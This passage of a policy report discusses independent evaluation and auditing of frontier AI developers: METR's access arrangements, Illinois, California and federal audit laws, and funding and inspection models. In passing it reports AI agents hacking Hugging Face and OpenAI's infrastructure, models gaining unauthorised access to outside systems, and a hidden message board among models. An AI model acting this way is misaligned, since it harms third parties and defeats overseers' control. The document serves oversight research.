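METR also acknowledges feeling pressure at OpenAI. It did not want its report to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and it says this concern affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR had no fee to lose, but its next investigation would depend on an invitation, much as a Gujarat auditor's next contract depended on the plant.

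The limits on the investigation soon became a political issue. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the period as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, OpenAI set a longer period, starting on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

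The senator's complaint is therefore largely fair, although OpenAI shared more data when the investigators asked for it. Because of its end date, the investigation also did not cover 13 to 19 July, when the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Why developers set limits

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. Someone who steals an evaluator's login details might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. An evaluator who knows how a monitor works also knows how to get around it. Evaluators who visit several rival companies may carry ideas from one to the next without meaning to.

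Outside evaluation also carries legal risks. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security consultant it had hired. A developer that invites a frank investigation may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that a competitor avoids by inviting nobody.

A shortage of experts limits outside evaluation even when a developer is willing to allow it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with a few specialised private evaluators and government bodies. Staff METR sends to one company cannot test another company's model at the same time. Developers also have to take engineers off other work to explain their systems and supervise the evaluators.

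Working on site eases some of these problems. The evaluator can use the developer's laptop in the developer's office, and the developer can record what they open and check what they take away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. The developer's own employees may face no such restriction, so in some respects an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than they do. These precautions weaken the case for keeping evaluators away from sensitive systems, though a developer may still need to keep some details out of a public report.

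### The commitments of September 2026

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access. Both companies had reason to respond to the summer's incidents, including three at Anthropic in which models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

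By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table compares this arrangement with the two earlier assessments and uses the redaction rules Amodei proposed in September.

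| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff on site | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days | Ongoing |
| Subject | Part of its agent monitoring | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Models and safety practices |
| Developer may redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party |

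Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's terms, but "commercially sensitive" is a broad category. Evidence that a company's monitoring works badly could help its competitors as well as embarrass it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the evaluator state whether each redaction affects its conclusions. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious unresolved concerns to the board.

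One risk of ongoing access is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see things as the staff do. The US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, faces a similar problem. But the regulator employs those inspectors and the plant cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary.

Evaluators also rely on employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak soon after Altman's commitment, which may have made employees feel less free to do so.

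### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Under an agreement announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

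Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture also has more Claude Code users than any other Anthropic customer. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

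This is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties. Anthropic's own October criteria for independence also include not depending financially or operationally on the developer. Accenture could argue that it is too big to depend on one client, since even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, against revenue of about $70 billion. But the same money could matter a great deal to Faculty, whose staff will do the evaluating. A damaging report on Claude would also make it harder for their colleagues to sell Claude to other companies.

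Accenture can hire and train many more evaluators than small nonprofits can, and it knows more about how businesses use AI in practice. A shared fund that paid Accenture and assigned it to a different developer would keep those advantages and remove much of the conflict of interest.

### What METR added to Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them since 2025. For its first review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In later reviews, it drew on passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five such redactions. It judged that publishing the passages would have done some harm to Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It accepted Anthropic's reasons for four of them, but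 thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as "public safety reasons" for the fifth.

METR's reviews can also lead to changes in the reports. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR issued two versions of a review in May 2026 because it expected Anthropic to revise the section under review.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Readers of the public version had to trust the company's choice of evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the report reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

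METR could check some of what Anthropic had omitted. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

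If good safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model may still be safe, but each improvement in the model removes some of the protection when the risk is low because the model's ability is limited.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of this acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

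Here the public has to take much more on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR's conclusion was unwelcome enough to suggest that METR was not simply repeating the company's view. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and readers cannot check how it interpreted the redacted evidence.

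A second evaluator could check METR's estimate if Anthropic gave it the same data and it made its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

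## Laws and proposals for independent checks on frontier AI

METR could investigate Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies allowed it to. Illinois has passed a law that will take that decision away from developers starting in 2028. California has set up a system for approving reviewers, and a bill in the U.S. Congress would go further than either state. But under all three, the developer still picks the reviewer and pays for the work.

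### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

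From January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met these duties. The audit mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises. The Act lists topics that the framework must cover but doesn't define how much risk is too much, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

The Act bars an auditor if either side "has a financial interest in the other party", and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be barred. It is less clear whether Accenture would be barred from auditing Anthropic, because the Act does not define a financial interest and Accenture's tie is a business partnership around Claude. The Act also doesn't restrict the dismissal of auditors or require their rotation, so a developer can hire a different auditor the year after a critical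 report.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the state. It must describe and justify its redactions, but the Act doesn't assign any official to check them against the full report.

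The Act's whistleblower clause protects staff who report to state and federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. A safety researcher in Tomek Korbak's position would have to rely on other laws for protection.

A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Nobody is responsible for rechecking the auditor's work.

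### California and Connecticut approve reviewers that nobody has to use

California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. One creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by January 2028 and can suspend or end a designation. No developer has to hire an IVO.

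Under these criteria, an IVO should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. It may accept payment from that company at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The criteria also require that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgment. They do not limit how much of its income can come from one developer, though the agency could add a limit.

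Developers have a modest incentive to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have let developers earn a shield from such lawsuits, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Dropping the shield was probably wise, because the shield would have given developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

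The second bill, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject at the client during the previous 12 months. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also banned taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final text lets an auditor seek one as soon as the audit ends.

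AB 1405 lets the state check auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register, and auditors may not retaliate against their own employees for speaking up. However, an investigation starts with a complaint, and few outsiders will know enough to complain because the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the client.

Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as "premature" because no objective standards exist for judging an AI auditor's quality. The Chamber warned that a register without standards would create distrust. The final law partly answers this objection by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. But waiting for perfect standards would leave the state with no record of who is auditing what. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future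 of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

Connecticut's pilot, which became law in spring 2026, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and a company that passes could use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The scheme is voluntary (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

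In Europe, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes situations that require an independent assessment. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, welcome this but point out that demand for assessments is growing without a suitable way to pay for them. Many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they check.

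### The FRONTIER Act would add a licence and a stop order

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce.

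This IVO would have a harder job than the Illinois auditor. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. It might have to weigh hoped-for medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death. Honest experts could easily disagree on such a judgment, so a paid reviewer could lean towards the client without noticing.

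To discourage deliberate leniency, the bill requires that an IVO lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a reason to report dangers even if its client ignores the reports. However, the penalty applies only once the failure is discovered, and an IVO could collect fees for years before then.

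The bill also covers the last of the four steps, acting on the report. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could cost $10 million a day.

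To get a licence, an IVO must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is an odd test for an organisation whose main customers would be AI developers. Officials would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, in which they would have to decide how much of its income an IVO can take from one developer.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act's IVOs (proposed) |
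|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer use a reviewer? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, if very large |
| Who selects the reviewer? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who can remove the reviewer? | Developer | Developer; the state can end a designation or registration | Commerce Department can revoke the licence |
| Who sees the findings? | Developer; the state and public get a redacted report | Developer | Developer and federal officials |
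| Who checks the reviewer? | Nobody | State agency | Commerce Department; Congress's GAO reports yearly on IVOs' independence |

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as a target in their summary. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

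Kalkar and colleagues criticise most of these laws for concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. The mortgage lender with the hurried loan officer would learn nothing from an Illinois audit of the company that built its model. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to check AI where people use it as well.

### Four other arrangements

The main proposals for stronger checks answer the same questions differently.

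| | Audit under stricter rules | Pooled fund | Liability insurer | Resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Developer, with limits on shopping around | Fund | Insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | Government |
| Who pays? | Developer | All developers, through a levy | Developer, through its premium | Taxpayers or a levy |
| Who can remove the reviewer? | Developer or accrediting body | Fund or oversight body | Insurer; the developer can switch insurers | Government |
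| Who sees the full findings? | Company's board, sometimes a regulator | Developer and oversight body | Insurer | Government |
| Who checks the reviewer? | An "auditor of auditors" | Oversight body | Nobody, but the insurer pays for mistakes | The inspector's agency |

### Rules borrowed from financial auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for keeping private auditors and regulating them more strictly. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, so developers can hardly claim that outside scrutiny is impossible. This approach would also be the quickest to introduce because it builds on existing firms and contracts.

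The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company instead of one model. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is technically feasible yet, so even a fully independent auditor would still have to take some things on trust.

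To protect independence, the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. AB 1405 requires a cooling-off period in only one direction. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

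Financial auditing is an awkward model because it became this strict only after a disaster. Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then banned auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But companies still pay the auditors they hire, and the old audit scheme in Gujarat shows that rotating auditors and threatening to revoke their licences may achieve little on their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

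### A fund between the developer and the reviewer

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues cite this problem to argue that AI developers should pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose, pay and rotate the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Developers can afford this. Anthropic alone expects to put at least $200 million a year into its work with Accenture.

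Their fund would start with voluntary contributions, so a developer could leave after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board has a milder form of this problem, since Meta tops up the trust that pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment a legal duty, as it is for the drug companies whose fees support the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's reviews. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the state's cost of running its law, and could in principle collect money for the audits the same way.

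The levy must not depend on the reviewer's verdict, for the same reason that the patent office should not rely on fees from the patents it grants. Developers should pay in advance, because a fund that collected money at each product launch would have a financial incentive to favor launches.

People who make such proposals may have interests too. Kalkar and her co-authors belong to organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and could benefit from a compulsory fund. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but somebody other than evaluators should decide how large the fund needs to be.

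### How it would work for one release

This invented example combines the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose with the random assignment and back-checks from Gujarat. In it, six developers each release a model every two months, about the current average for leading developers.

1. In January, all six developers pay their levy for the year.
2. On 1 March, one of them tells the fund that it wants to release a model in May. The fund excludes evaluation teams that hold shares in the developer, do other business with it or employ its recent staff, and then draws one of the remaining teams at random. The developer can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
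3. The team writes down what it will test and what access it needs. If the developer refuses, an arbitrator decides. If the information still doesn't arrive, the team can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer can't get a pass by hiding things.
4. The team tests the model for six weeks and spends two more writing the report. The fund pays it $2 million in stages, whatever it finds.
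5. The developer and a public oversight body receive the full report at the same time. The public gets a shorter statement of the result and its limits.
6. The oversight body draws one evaluation in five at random. Another team repeats it on the same version of the model without seeing the first team's results.
7. A team that keeps missing what others find gets fewer assignments, and may lose its right to evaluate.

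The six developers release 36 models a year, so the fund pays for 43 evaluations, including about seven back-checks. The fund can cover the total cost of $86 million if each developer contributes about $14 million.

None of these steps stops a dangerous release. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply evidence and leave decisions to regulators and courts, so the fund would need something like the FRONTIER Act's stop order alongside it.

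### When only three teams are qualified

A team that spends eight weeks on each evaluation can complete six a year, so the fund needs at least eight teams. If only three teams are good enough, they can complete 18 evaluations, which covers 15 releases and three back-checks. The other 21 releases would go out unchecked or wait in a queue.

Random assignment also stops working well with only three teams. Each team would get the same developer every third time on average, and if two of the three had a conflict of interest, the developer would know which team was coming. Back-checks would suffer even more. If a team exposed a rival's mistake in March, that rival might be checking the team's work in June, so all three could benefit from going easy on one another.

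Real conditions may be closer to three teams than to eight. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share social circles and ways of thinking with developers' staff, so even evaluators with no financial stake may overlook the same dangers.

A fund could still do several useful things with three teams:

- It could save full evaluations for models that are substantially new, and give minor updates a short automated test.
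- It could repeat a sample of individual tests from every evaluation instead of repeating a few whole evaluations. That would take less time and provide many more comparisons per team, though it would not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.
- It could let specialists work under a lead team, so that a small biology group need not also be expert in hacking.
- It could spend part of the levy on training and on grants for new teams.

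A firm date for mandatory audits should also attract people to the field. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build expertise. That is enough time to train some evaluators, but probably not many who can find a flaw as obscure as the one METR found at Anthropic.

### Delay and leaks

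An eight-week evaluation is as long as the usual gap between releases. If evaluators start only when a model is finished, they could delay each launch by two months. They could start earlier, on partly trained versions. A team already familiar with the developer's systems would also need less time, although keeping the same team gives up some of the benefit of random assignment. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois doesn't delay launches, but a model could be on sale for months before the auditor looked at it.

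Some delay may be worth accepting. Anthropic chose to postpone its next training run by six weeks while its rivals carried on. A compulsory wait would put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its American competitors would have to wait too. Foreign developers might not have to, which is the best argument for keeping evaluations short.

Developers worry more about their secrets when reviewers are assigned, because they can't pick people they already trust. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators, work in controlled environments, and loss of designation for anyone who mishandles confidential material. These conditions are sensible, but a developer could use them as an excuse to refuse access, for example by declaring its monitoring logs too sensitive for any outsider. An arbitrator who can order access under strict conditions would guard against that better than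 a confidentiality clause that the developer interprets itself.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring independent verification organizations (IVOs). An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claim, whereas an IVO that approves a dangerous model has already received its fee.

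Boiler inspection is a good precedent for independent checks on frontier AI. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices.

Koivula and Tlaie think insurance is hard to rely on for frontier AI, at least without strong liability laws, because a model could cause an unprecedented loss in many countries at once. Boilers exploded one at a time, so insurers could learn from each accident. AI insurers could learn something from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, though frequent small losses may be a poor basis for predicting a rare, enormous one. Where they lack data, they could charge more or demand inspections.

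Limits on cover also weaken an insurer's incentive to pay for inspections. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers $1 billion, the expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. It would not spend more than that on an inspection, even one that removed the risk entirely. Raising the required cover would help until the possible loss exceeded what any insurer could pay.

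Insurance therefore seems best suited to large but ordinary harms, such as data breaches and faulty medical advice. For catastrophes, the model has to be checked by someone who still has a reason to prevent losses above $1 billion.

### Government inspectors who stay

A government could also place its own inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, the inspectors would not need the company's permission to be there.

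The strongest argument for resident inspectors is the timing of recent incidents. OpenAI discovered its models' message board only after the models had attacked Hugging Face during testing. A yearly auditor would probably have arrived too late, and a reviewer hired for a product release would have had no reason to be there. A resident inspector with access to the logs would at least have had a chance to find the message board in time.

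Finding suitable inspectors would be difficult, because governments pay far less than AI companies. A levy could fund higher salaries if the law exempted inspectors from the usual pay scales. Nuclear inspectors can check a plant against detailed technical rules, but an AI inspector today would often have only the developer's framework and their own judgment. This would make a finding harder to defend when a company disputes it.

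Political pressure is the other serious worry. A government can tell inspectors to be lenient if it wants its companies to win a race, or harsh if it dislikes a particular company. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this pressure because the official who licenses IVOs would be an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. The bill offers some protection through expert panels, yearly GAO reports and court review of stop orders. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to keep the body that designates IVOs at some distance from politics, perhaps by making it a nonprofit.

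A nonprofit can fall under the industry's influence instead, especially if most of the people who understand the subject have worked for a developer. Either kind of pressure would be harder to apply if the work were split between a public inspector who watched daily operations and private teams sent by a fund to test new models. Each could report what the other had missed, and a minister who wanted a favourable answer would have to pressure both.
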